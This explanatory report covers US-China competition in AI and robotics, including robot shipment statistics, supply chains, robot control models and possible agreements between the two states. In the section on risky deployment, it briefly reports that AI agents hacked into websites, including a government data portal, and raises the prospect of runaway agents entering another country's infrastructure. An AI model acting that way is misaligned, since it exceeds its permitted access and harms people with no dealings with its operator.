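# US-China competition in robotics and AI, and the prospects for agreements limiting risky deployment

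## The competition, the technologies and the kinds of agreement

The United States and China are the world's two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI). They compete to build the most capable AI models, to secure the chips that run them, and to fill factories, warehouses and eventually homes with robots. Both governments also fear some of what the technology could do. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on its risks and benefits and to set up a direct line for AI incidents, but neither step limits the technology itself. How much further they could go depends on what sort of promise each government is willing to make and which uses they want to restrict, since an armed drone, a chatbot and a factory robot endanger different people.

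### Two contests

Zhang (2026), who studies China at the University of Technology Sydney, splits the competition into "AI in the cloud" and "AI in steel". The first covers AI models and the data centres that train and run them. The United States has the advantage here because of its wealthy investors, giant cloud-computing companies, and laboratories that attract researchers from around the world. The second covers AI inside machines that sense, move and adapt. China's strengths here are its dense clusters of parts suppliers, manufacturing skills carried over from electric cars, and many factories in which to test the machines. Over the last five years, Chinese factories installed more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined, according to *Embodied AI* (2026), a study by MERICS, a Berlin institute that specialises in China.

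So a country can lead in one contest and trail in the other, even within the same machine. A Chinese industry ranking that MERICS cites gives the United States an A for robots' computing and data processing and a C for components such as motors, screws and sensors.

The contests in robotics and AI are linked because a robot that reacts to its surroundings needs a model, and the model needs chips. Most of the major Chinese robot makers use products from Nvidia, the US chip company, in some way, and MERICS finds that they still look to US-based research for advances in robot intelligence. Each government can therefore slow the other country's robot makers, the US through rules on chips and China through rules on motor magnets.

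Zhang goes further and argues that the steel contest will decide great-power competition in AI. That seems premature, since MERICS describes Chinese humanoid robots as imprecise, too expensive for wide use, and mostly confined to trials at particular sites.

### The machines and the models

An **industrial robot** is a programmable machine with several joints, usually a fixed arm, that does manufacturing work. The arms that the Japanese company FANUC and the Swiss-Swedish company ABB sell are typical. An engineer programs the movement, and the arm repeats it precisely thousands of times a day, without any understanding of what it is handling. Most robots in Chinese factories are of this kind.

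A **humanoid robot** is shaped roughly like a person so that it can work in places and with tools made for people. The Chinese company UBTech is testing its Walker humanoids in electric-car factories, where they inspect parts, sort materials and do simple assembly. The company's founder says that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as human workers.

**Embodied AI** means AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine. Chinese policy documents use the term widely, and the government's five-year plan to 2030 makes it a priority. The term covers self-driving cars as well as humanoid robots, and the Iron robot from the Chinese carmaker XPeng navigates with algorithms that come from autonomous driving. Much of what looks like embodied AI on video is not, however. MERICS points out that the dancing and kickboxing robots in company films seldom act autonomously,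 and instead follow a script or are steered remotely by a person.

A **robot control model** would replace the script and the person. It is a large neural network (software that learns its behaviour from examples) that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Engineers call many of these vision-language-action models. Google DeepMind originated the approach with RT-2. A person gives an instruction such as "put the cup on the tray", a language model interprets it using the camera image, and the network sends commands to the joints. No one has yet built a model that does this reliably for every task in every room. Galbot, a Chinese company, has separate models for gripping objects, navigation and work in shops, and MERICS takes their narrow scope as a sign of how hard full autonomy is.

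A **frontier model** is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at the time, such as the newest models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. **Compute** is the processing capacity needed to train or run a model. A frontier model requires a data centre with thousands of linked chips. A robot carries much less compute on board, for instance in one of Nvidia's Jetson modules, which UBTech, Unitree and other Chinese robot makers buy. The chips in these modules calculate fast, but they exchange data with memory rather slowly and cannot connect to other chips, so they are a poor substitute for the chips that train large models. US export controls have so far concentrated on other chips, though MERICS thinks this could change as the robot modules grow more powerful.

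### Three kinds of risky deployment

Deploying a technology means putting it into use. For the purposes of an agreement between states, deployment is risky when failure, misuse or loss of human control could cause grave harm.

*Weapons and military decisions.* An army can let a machine choose and attack targets, or let software decide whether an incoming signal is an attack and how to respond. Such weapons most endanger civilians, soldiers trying to surrender, and troops on the machine's own side if it misidentifies them as the enemy. A wrong response to a false alarm could endanger the populations of both countries.

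The usual remedy is human control, meaning that a person rather than a machine makes a specified decision. Both governments use language of this kind. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, told President Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that AI must always remain under human control. Earlier that month, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Both men were speaking of more than weapons, and their phrases don't specify which decisions a person has to make, or how much time and information that person must have. Without those details, even an officer with two seconds to approve a target is in some sense in control.

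*Frontier models.* A company can release a model, or run it on its own computers, before anyone understands what it can do. OpenAI has acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The victims of such an accident have no dealings with the company and may live in another country. The same is true of the victims of other dangers raised in the US-China talks, such as attacks on infrastructure or a biological weapon built with a model's help.

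A further danger, which exists only between rivals, is that one country could mistake an accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks what would happen if runaway agents from one country got into sensitive infrastructure in the other. He thinks it is unclear how Beijing or Washington would convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack. The response might then do far more harm than the intrusion.

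*Networked robots.* Unlike a chatbot, a robot that makes a mistake may drop a load on someone. Zhang therefore argues that robots need their own safety and liability rules, and should have to meet them before going on sale. Mistakes endanger people nearby, such as a worker on the same line, a patient in a care home or a child. (In early 2026 humanoids performed martial arts next to children on Chinese national television.) The network connection adds a risk of misuse. If a manufacturer can watch through a robot's cameras and control its limbs remotely, an intruder or a government with access to the manufacturer might do the same. Because one software update can reach every robot of a given model, a fault or an attack could affect many sites. In a port or a power station, it could also hurt people who are nowhere near the robot.

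These categories overlap. A control model that lets a robot walk through a warehouse may also work in an armed robot, and MERICS expects Chinese robot companies to find it increasingly hard to avoid military and police work. Still, the distinction helps in understanding which issues the two governments have taken up. Ahead of the November talks, The Straits Times listed the shared concerns as hacking, biological weapons, out-of-control agents, military use and mass surveillance, but not robots in homes and factories.

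### What an arrangement binds a state to

A **treaty** binds its parties under international law and can provide for inspections. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy an entire class of missiles and let inspectors verify the destruction. But a treaty binds a state only until it withdraws, as the United States did from that one in 2019. Treaties are also hard to conclude. In the United States, two thirds of the senators voting must consent. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told the news agency AFP that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

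A **political commitment** is a public promise between governments that has no legal force. A state that breaks it loses credibility, and the other side may stop keeping its half. Trump and Xi made commitments of this kind in September 2026. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes a summit that ended with plans for an incident line but no formal AI agreement. The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), and such memoranda are usually not legally binding either. The advantage of a political commitment is that two leaders can make it quickly and can include matters that neither would put before a legislature.

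A **communication channel** at most obliges each side to keep a line open and answer it, so that an accident is not mistaken for an attack. It forbids nothing else, and its value depends on the details. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that the White House announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the new channel or what each side would have to tell the other. A government can also suspend a channel just when tension rises. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023, and contacts through it have been limited since.

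A **shared technical standard** specifies how to build or test a product. A committee of the International Organization for Standardization, whose members are national standards bodies, is writing safety requirements for humanoid robots. China published its own national system of standards for humanoids and embodied AI in March 2026. Standards do not bind states by themselves, but they gain force when a regulator makes them a condition of sale, or when buyers and insurers insist on them. They cover how a company makes a robot safe enough to sell, but not whether a government should allow that robot in a given place. Their advantage is that engineers can often agree on them while their governments are quarrelling. If the engineers fail to agree, Zhang expects companies to design separate versions of their products for a US-led and a China-led market.

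**Parallel unilateral restraint** means that each side chooses to hold back, hoping the other will do the same. They sign no agreement, and either can stop without breaking its word. In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons this way, announcing their cuts within days of each other.

In AI, there is some basis for restraint on the American side. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the companies are to monitor their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team and an outside auditor check the monitoring, and report to an independent committee of the board. The firm adds that a company that breaks a public promise of this kind may face action for deceptive practices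 or for misleading its investors. No comparable authority can act against a state that breaks its promises. The accord also doesn't cover any Chinese company. A week before signing it, Trump had told the United Nations that his government would encourage the technology and "not rein it in", whereas a government that wanted its rival to copy its caution would normally publicise that caution.

### "Super intelligence" and "AI"

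In that speech to the United Nations, on 22 September 2026, Trump also announced that US documents would stop using the term "artificial intelligence". Walker's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (2026) quotes him as saying that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake and it is not fake". A week later he signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in their letters, websites, reports and policy papers. According to The National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026), the order gives a slightly different reason, that today's most advanced systems go well beyond what people had in mind when they coined the older term. Politics may also have played a part, since Walker places the campaign for a new name amid protests over data centres and worry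 about jobs.

The change does not alter the law. SI keeps AI's statutory definition, which Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026) gives as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The order gave the president's science adviser until late November 2026 to propose a new definition, which only Congress can enact, but did not require the adviser to publish the proposal.

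China still uses the term "AI", although the White House stated after the September summit that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this, and The Straits Times' *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying only that China "respects the US side's wording". Xinhua's account of the summit refers to a "China-U.S. AI dialogue", which is the same dialogue that the White House calls the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Similarly, "SI incidents" in American texts and "AI-related incidents" in Chinese texts mean the same thing.

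Researchers had been using the word for something else since the 1990s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in 1998 as an intellect far smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, as the Greek news site Reporter.gr recalls in its report on the renaming, *Ο Τραμπ αλλάζει όνομα και στην τεχνολογία*. Negotiators who wanted to restrict "super intelligence" would have to say whether they meant the term as the American statute defines it, which includes a program that recommends films, or in Bostrom's sense, which describes a machine that nobody has yet built.

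## How China, the United States and other countries compare in robots

How far ahead China is in robots depends a good deal on the measure. Chinese factories installed about nine times as many industrial robots as American factories in 2025, but American factories still have more robots per worker. China's lead is widest in humanoids, which mostly entertain people or record training data.

### Robots in factories

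The usual source for such comparisons is the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a non-profit association whose members include robot makers. Its president is also an executive at Teradyne Robotics, as Popa notes in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (2026), which is a reason to trust its forecasts a little less, but its counts of past installations are still the standard ones. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), the world's factories now use 5 million industrial robots, 9% more than a year earlier. They installed 603,000 in 2025, 59% of them in China. The table lists each country's installations alongside the density figures from IFR's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026).

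| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 193 |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% | 323 |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% | 452 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,066 |
| Germany | fewer than 25,000 | −8% | 469 |

Robot density is the number of robots in use divided by the number of manufacturing employees. China and Japan make a good example of how differently stock and density rank countries. In 2024 China had just over 2 million robots in use, The Robot Report (2025) noted, and Japan came second with about 450,000. But China had only 166 robots per 10,000 workers, and Japan had 446. One can work back from these numbers to the size of each workforce:

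- China: 2,000,000 ÷ 166 × 10,000 ≈ 120 million workers
- Japan: 450,000 ÷ 446 × 10,000 ≈ 10 million workers

China had more than four times as many robots as Japan and about twelve times as many workers. To match Japan's density, it would have needed about 5.4 million robots, more than all the world's factories use today. The total number of robots is a better guide to how large an industry of suppliers, installers and repairers a country can support, while density is a better guide to how automated its typical factory is.

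Density is also the less reliable measure, because it depends on employment statistics that governments revise. The IFR ranked China third in the world for 2023, with 470 robots per 10,000 workers. It then adopted newer labour data from China's statistics bureau, and China fell to 22nd for 2024, according to The Robot Report, even though its factories had kept adding robots. For South Korea, the IFR gave a figure of 1,220 for 2024 and now gives 1,066. Korean factories are unlikely to have scrapped an eighth of their robots in a year, so a change in the underlying data seems the better explanation.

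By a rough calculation, the United States and China install new robots at about the same rate relative to their manufacturing workforces. The United States installed 38,500 robots for about 12.7 million manufacturing workers, or 30 per 10,000. China installed 354,000 for some 120 million, or 29 per 10,000. The comparison somewhat overstates US progress, because a larger share of its new robots presumably replace old ones. Between 2020 and 2025, robot density rose by 147% in China and by about 24% in North America.

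Chinese brands now also supply most of the industrial robots sold in China. They sold 195,000 there in 2025, 55% of the market, compared with about 28% a decade earlier. Their share fell from 57% in 2024 because foreign suppliers' sales grew by 27% and theirs by only 15%. Foreign suppliers sold roughly 159,000 robots in China, about four times as many as American factories installed from all suppliers, so they have a lot to lose if the Chinese market closes to them or shrinks.

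Demand in China varies by industry. According to Popa, electronics companies bought the most robots (96,400), while carmakers installed 38% more than the year before and textile companies 92% fewer. The IFR expects the Chinese market to grow by 5% to 10% a year until 2029, more slowly than in 2025 but from a very large base.

### Who ships the humanoids

Counts of humanoid robots for 2025 differ widely. The IFR found about 7,000, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026). The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000, according to TechNode (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) reports 16,000, and the research firm IDC counted around 18,000, according to CGTN's *IDC report* (2026).

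Part of the gap comes from definitions. The IFR counts only autonomous robots for industrial and professional service use, leaving out consumer and military models, but it doesn't require legs. The two largest makers, AgiBot of Shanghai and Unitree of Hangzhou, disagree on whether legs should matter. AgiBot sells some models on wheels, and Unitree has complained for months that these are not humanoids, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). Unitree might well rank first if only walking robots were counted.

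Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 (Smart Analytics Global, a Californian firm) to nearly 25,000 (IDC). According to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), a Chinese industry alliance claims more than 30,000 for Chinese companies alone, but the alliance has an interest in reporting a high number.

The next table uses Omdia's figures for individual makers in 2025 and Counterpoint's for 2026. Counterpoint Research (2026) published shipments for the first half of the year. The third-quarter figures are a world total of 16,000 multiplied by Counterpoint's market shares, which appear in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

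| Maker | 2025 | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 5,168 | 9,700 | about 4,600 |
| Unitree | 4,200 | over 7,000 | about 4,200 |
| UBTech | 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 3,200 |
| Galbot | not given | over 1,100 | about 800 |
| Leju | not given | 650 | outside the top five |
| Booster Robotics | not given | outside the top five | about 850 |

All six are Chinese. CGTN (2026) reported that the American makers Tesla, Figure and Agility each shipped between 150 and 500 humanoids in 2025. Counterpoint's figure for Tesla is higher, at nearly 5% of that year's installations, or almost 800 robots. Smart Analytics Global puts Chinese makers' share of shipments in the first half of 2026 at more than 97%, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). That leaves fewer than 600 robots for all other makers combined. Boston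 Dynamics, an American company owned by Hyundai, has not yet deployed its Atlas robot on a large scale.

### Does China have 80% of the market?

The claim that China has about 80% of the humanoid robot market can refer to the share made by Chinese companies or the share installed in China, whoever made them. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) repeats a Xinhua figure that Chinese companies produced 14,400 humanoids in 2025, roughly 80% of the world total. Fortune (2026) cites a similar Barclays estimate of around 85%. Counterpoint put China's share of 2025 installations at more than 80%.

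IDC put China's share of global humanoid robot shipments at 77.9% in the first half of 2026. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) says China "shipped" that share, which could mean either that Chinese companies made the robots or that the robots were sold in China. If IDC meant robots made by Chinese companies, its figure conflicts sharply with all the other estimates. Counterpoint's five largest companies, all Chinese, together had 86% of shipments in the same months, not counting smaller Chinese companies.

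The 80% figure for Chinese makers' share is fair for 2025 but too low for 2026. The market is small, however. IDC estimates the revenue from all humanoids sold in 2025 at about $440 million, or some $24,000 per robot. There is less evidence on China's share of revenue, but Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* finds that the top three companies, all Chinese, took more than half.

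In the first half of 2026, 33.6% of humanoid robots went into entertainment and performance and 27% into research and data production, according to Counterpoint figures reported by El Diario Web. Another 19% guided visitors in public places, while 12.8% went into manufacturing and 4.9% into logistics.

This seems to conflict with Smart Analytics Global's report that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments. But the two firms may be using different labels. Counterpoint's own categories also add up to 70% if "commercial" includes robots that dance for hire and robots that greet visitors. The 70% figure therefore may not show that humanoids are being used in factories.

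Some humanoid robots are bought to produce training data. In a training centre, people steer robots through tasks such as folding clothes or sorting parts, and a control model learns from the recordings. Leju has supplied several of these centres, and Chinese local governments pay for many of them. The purchases may prove worthwhile later if the data turn out to be useful. For now, part of the demand for humanoids comes from public spending on improving them, and that demand could end when the funding ends.

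### How much useful work they do

If 12.8% of about 22,000 humanoids went to manufacturers, then manufacturers worldwide received about 2,800 in six months. Factories install more industrial robots than that in two days. Humanoids are also far outnumbered by professional service robots, such as wheeled carriers and cleaning machines. Makers shipped almost 250,000 of those in 2025, according to the IFR (2026).

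Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters in a report carried by The Straits Times that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 did no productive work. She said carmakers were running pilots with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants". In December 2026, after a year of rapid growth, Counterpoint still described humanoids in factories and warehouses as at the proof-of-concept stage, and expected clearer growth there only in the first half of 2027.

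Few companies publish measurements that would let an outsider judge a pilot, rather than rough estimates such as the UBTech founder's. Figure gave one of the more detailed accounts in November 2025. It said its robots had worked for 11 months at BMW's plant in South Carolina, picking up sheet-metal parts and placing them on a fixture for welding. They loaded more than 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours of operation, or about 72 an hour.

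Figure's targets were a cycle of 84 seconds, correct placement more than 99% of the time in each shift, and no human intervention, but these targets don't show how the robots performed. The company named the forearm as the part that failed most but did not publish the number of hours between failures. The parts count doesn't show what the work cost. An ordinary industrial arm with a well-designed feeder could do the same job, and might do it faster.

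AgiBot's wheeled G2 robots load machines and assemble parts for Longcheer, an electronics company, and Joyson, which makes car components. Counterpoint reports that the robots' contribution to productivity is rising steadily, but gives no rate. Galbot's robots may face a harder test in Chinese pharmacies, where the company's project with Meituan, a delivery company, has moved from a pilot into daily business. Counterpoint argues that shops that stay open around the clock and have constantly changing stock expose faults that laboratory tests miss. That seems right, and a year's record of errors in such shops would be more informative than most demonstrations.

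The growth in late 2026 came mainly from robots that entertain, greet and guide visitors. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in Chimelong's theme parks by the end of the year. UBTech's shipments tripled, helped by a lifelike new range for reception desks, exhibitions and guided tours. Customers are paying for these robots, and one that loses its place in a speech does little damage. But success in this work is weak evidence that the same company could supply a robot that can install a car door.

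Races test a different set of abilities. In the first humanoid half marathon in Beijing, in April 2025, only six of 21 robots finished. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) found significant advances in scale and technical complexity at the 2026 race. Running 21 kilometres tests balance, batteries, cooling and the endurance of the leg joints. A warehouse robot also needs to work without overheating. But a running robot hardly uses its hands. It doesn't have to recognise an unfamiliar object, recover from dropping it, or repeat a delicate movement for eight hours, which are the abilities a factory would pay for.

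AI is also entering factories in machines other than humanoids. IDC (2026) values the Chinese market for embodied AI in industry at 5.74 billion yuan in 2025. Of this, 3.62 billion yuan went on applications that use industrial robots with conventional bodies, plus cameras and software that let them adjust to what the cameras detect. A country could therefore do very well in embodied AI even if humanoids fell short of expectations.

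### How Beijing drives adoption

China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 directs AI research towards physical uses, with robots as a main source of growth, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). The plan works through lower-level officials rather than by legally requiring companies to buy robots. Automate UK, a British trade association, quotes Takayuki Ito, then the IFR's president, as saying that thousands of industrial and regional plans now have to align with the national one. A provincial government that wants to please Beijing can open a training centre, invest in a local robot company or subsidise purchases, and many have done so at the same time.

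China's central government is also raising money for fields such as AI and robotics. In March 2025 its planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, announced a venture capital fund meant to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan (about $138 billion) over 20 years from local governments and private investors. That target covers all the fund's fields, so humanoid robot makers would receive only part of it.

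In June 2026 China's industry ministry joined the state-assets regulator in a programme to promote the adoption of robots. The regulator supervises the largest state-owned companies, including carmakers, shipbuilders and power grid operators. These companies can try out robots that do not yet pay for themselves, which private factory owners usually can't do. This gives robot makers experience on real production lines, but they may also get orders from managers who care more about satisfying the regulator than about whether the robots work.

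In November 2025 China's planning agency warned that the country had more than 150 humanoid robot makers, over half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries, and that very similar products might flood the market. Regulators have since moved to slow the rush of humanoid companies to the stock exchange, according to Taralej's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* (2026), a Bulgarian report that draws on Euronews. These steps will probably not restrain local governments, since each would prefer that robot companies close in other provinces rather than its own.

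### What Washington does instead

The United States has nothing on this scale for promoting robots. The proposed National Commission on Robotics Act would create a commission to study the industry and advise the government, but not to buy robots or finance factories. Such advice can still matter. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, called for large subsidies to chip factories, and Congress passed them in 2022. But that took four years, and on recent trends China would install well over a million industrial robots in another four.

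The Association for Advancing Automation, which represents American robot suppliers and users, has been asking since early 2025 for a national robotics strategy with tax incentives and a federal office to run it. In December 2025 Politico reported that the Trump administration was considering an executive order on robotics.

Since 2025, federal tax law has given American companies a substantial benefit by letting them deduct the full cost of new machinery in the year they start using it. This lowers the effective price of a Japanese robot as much as an American one, so it encourages the use of robots in the United States but does little to create companies that make them. Washington's ban on new foreign robots is meant to help create such companies by keeping competitors out.

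### A dire position or a Chinese bubble

Those who call the American position dire worry mainly about what happens as production grows. The research firm SemiAnalysis argued in March 2025 that a country that makes robots in large numbers will make them more cheaply, improve them faster, and eventually use robots to build more robots. China has the factories and suppliers to start this cycle, and the United States may find it hard to catch up later. Shipments since then fit the first part of this argument. AgiBot and Unitree each shipped more humanoids in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and they are learning from robots in use, while Tesla still lacks suppliers for many of Optimus's parts.

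Sceptics can question how much demand there is behind these shipments. A company that hires a dancing robot for a shopping centre may not hire it again once the novelty fades. More than 140 Chinese companies make humanoids, but only about 15% of world shipments come from companies outside the five largest. Unitree's shares rose steeply on their debut and then fell sharply. Forecasts have also exceeded any orders that could justify them. IDC raised its forecast for 2030 shipments from 510,000 in April 2026 to more than 750,000 by September. Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 shipments for 2026 would require more than 50,000 in the last quarter, three times as many as in the quarter before.

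Some of the leading companies are making money, which is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that the industry is a bubble. Unitree's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 1.8 billion yuan, 56% more than a year earlier, and its net profit more than tripled to 387 million yuan. AgiBot's revenue was nearly 2 billion yuan in the first half alone. But Unitree's revenue grew far more slowly than Counterpoint's count of humanoids worldwide, which nearly quadrupled in the first half. The comparison is loose because Unitree also sells four-legged robots, but it is consistent with rapidly falling prices.

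A bubble in humanoid robots could still leave China with a lasting lead. Chinese solar panel makers went through several rounds of overcapacity and bankruptcy, and the survivors came to supply most of the world. If humanoid makers follow that path, investors and local governments will lose money, but the motor factories, trained engineers and recorded data will remain. Washington has more reason to worry about this prospect, and about the 354,000 industrial robots, than about the number of humanoids. A collapse in humanoid orders would barely affect demand for industrial robots, which Chinese electronics and car factories buy for work the robots already do well.

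## What a capable robot needs: parts, control software and training data

Chinese companies ship most of the world's humanoid robots, but they don't make all the parts. A Chinese humanoid might have magnets from Ningbo, screws from Germany and a computer that Nvidia designed in California. The robot also needs a control model and recordings to train that model on, and Chinese companies have caught up quickly in both since 2025.

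### Inside the joints

A humanoid has a few dozen joints. An **actuator** moves each one, and typically consists of a motor, a gear or screw, and sensors. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts actuators at 40 to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts.

In the motor, current flowing through coils makes them push against permanent magnets. The strongest magnets contain neodymium, one of the rare earth metals. With weaker magnets, a motor has to be bigger and heavier to produce the same force, and a heavier motor in the forearm means the shoulder needs a stronger motor to lift the arm.

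Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, so most joints need a reducer, a compact set of gears. A reducer with a ratio of 100 to 1 slows a motor from 3,000 turns a minute to 30 and multiplies its turning force almost a hundredfold. It must also have hardly any play. If a shoulder is loose by a tenth of a degree, a hand 60 centimetres away can be off by a millimetre, which is enough to miss a socket. Many designs use a screw in the legs instead. The motor turns a threaded shaft, which drives a nut along its length to push the limb like a piston.

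Sensors in the joints measure angle and force, while cameras and sometimes lidar (which measures distance with laser light) sense the surroundings. The battery limits how long the robot can work between charges. The onboard computer runs the control model and keeps the robot balanced.

| Part | Strongest suppliers |
|---|---|
| Rare-earth magnets | China |
| Batteries | China, followed by South Korea and Japan |
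| Motors | China for low-cost models, Japan and Germany for the most advanced |
| Precision reducers | Japan (Harmonic Drive, Nabtesco) |
| High-end screws | Germany (Schaeffler) and Japan (THK, NSK) |
| Sensors | China for cameras and lidar of the kind used in cars; the United States, Japan and Germany for sensing movement |
| Onboard computers | United States (Nvidia) |

Electric cars explain much of this pattern. Making them takes millions of magnets, motors and batteries, so Chinese suppliers had made these parts cheap before humanoid makers needed them. The carmaker GAC, for example, uses batteries derived from its electric cars in its GoMate robot. Cars have much less use for precision reducers. Schaeffler, THK and NSK still supply 90% of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning, according to MERICS. In the industry ranking that gave the United States a C for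 components, Japan got an A, and China and Europe each got a B.

China is often said to hold 63% of the humanoid supply chain. CIW News' *China Holds 63% of Global Humanoid Robot Supply Chain* traces the figure to a Morgan Stanley study, and MERICS describes it as a share of the key companies. A count of companies gives a minor magnet maker the same weight as a firm that dominates the market for screws. CIW News also says China's strongest segment is parts of the robot's body, but puts its share there at 45%, which is hard to reconcile with 63% overall.

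It is hard to tell how fast China is closing the remaining gaps, because none of the sources cited here measures the rate of progress. *Humanoid Robots*, an October 2024 paper by the staff of the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, found Chinese robotics firms behind in precision, durability, reliability and movement sensors. Writing in The Wire China in early 2026, Sunny Cheung and Nathanael Cheng of the Taiwanese think tank DSET still listed precision reducers, advanced servo motors and high-performance ball screws as parts for which China depends on foreign suppliers. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* reports that Chinese suppliers are trying new designs, materials and manufacturing methods to make their parts more precise. Chinese makers of cheaper robots may not need to wait for more precise parts, since a robot that greets visitors can work with less precise joints.

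### A parts bill with and without China

Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts for one humanoid cost about $46,000 from Chinese suppliers and nearly $130,000 without them, as quoted in the investment newsletter *Humanoid Buy #2* (Trader Joe, 2026). These figures exclude assembly, software development, repairs and profit.

A rough calculation shows how much of the gap actuators could explain. Suppose they make up half the cost of the Chinese-supplied robot, the middle of McKinsey's range, and that everything else costs the same from other countries:

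- With Chinese suppliers: $23,000 for actuators + $23,000 for everything else = $46,000
- Without them: $107,000 for actuators + $23,000 for everything else = $130,000

The actuators would have to cost more than four and a half times as much. That seems high even for small production runs, so other parts presumably cost more outside China too.

The ratio between the two totals is more useful than either total because humanoids differ so much. Unitree's small G1 sells for around €11,650, and IDC's figures imply an average price of about $24,000 for the humanoids sold in 2025, so most of them can hardly contain $46,000 of parts. That estimate makes more sense for a full-size robot with capable hands. It will also become outdated quickly, since the USCC paper cites a Goldman Sachs finding that manufacturing costs fell by 40% between 2023 and 2024.

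Even the Chinese price is too high for most factories. The Chinese broker Guotai Securities, which MERICS cites, calculates that a humanoid replacing a worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year can cost at most 160,000 yuan if it is to pay for itself in two years. The $46,000 in parts alone comes to about 330,000 yuan. If the robot is only half as efficient as a worker, as UBTech's founder says, the break-even price falls to 80,000 yuan. Better software could therefore improve the economics as much as cheaper parts would.

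### From a camera image to a movement

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the Chinese phone and car maker Xiaomi, describes a robot control model in enough detail to follow it through one cycle.

1. The robot's cameras take pictures, and a person gives an instruction such as "put the shoes on the rack".
2. A vision-language model, which has already learned from large numbers of images and texts, turns the pictures and words into lists of numbers. These encode which objects are present, where they are, and which of them the instruction refers to. Xiaomi uses Qwen3-VL, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.
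3. A smaller network, the action module, combines this encoding with the current position of the arms. Its output is an action chunk, a short sequence of movements for the grippers and, on a mobile robot, for the waist and wheels.
4. Conventional control software converts the gripper movements into joint angles, and the motors carry them out.
5. The cameras take new pictures and the cycle starts again.

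The action module starts from random numbers and turns them into a movement. Engineers call the method flow matching. During training, the computer mixes a correct movement *a*, taken from a recording, with random noise *ε*:

x = τa + (1 − τ)ε

x is pure noise when τ is 0 and the correct movement when τ is 1. The network learns to estimate the direction from noise to movement, *a − ε*, given the image, the instruction and x. To produce a movement, it starts from noise and takes five steps, each a fifth of the estimated distance.

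For example, suppose the gripper should move 10 millimetres forward and the random starting value is −5. The difference is 15, so each of five equal steps adds 3, and the value goes from −5 to −2, 1, 4, 7 and 10. The real network isn't given the answer in advance, so it makes a new estimate at every step, for all the movements in the chunk at once.

Starting from noise helps when the recordings show more than one way to do a task. If people sometimes reached around a cup on the left and sometimes on the right, a network that learned the average would reach straight ahead and knock the cup over. Different random starts let the module produce a path on one side or the other.

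The cycle has to be fast, because objects slip and people get in the way. *TurboVLA* (2026) presents a compact model that runs 32 times a second on a consumer Nvidia graphics card, using less than a gigabyte of the card's memory. The model succeeded in 1,952 of 2,000 trials on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks.

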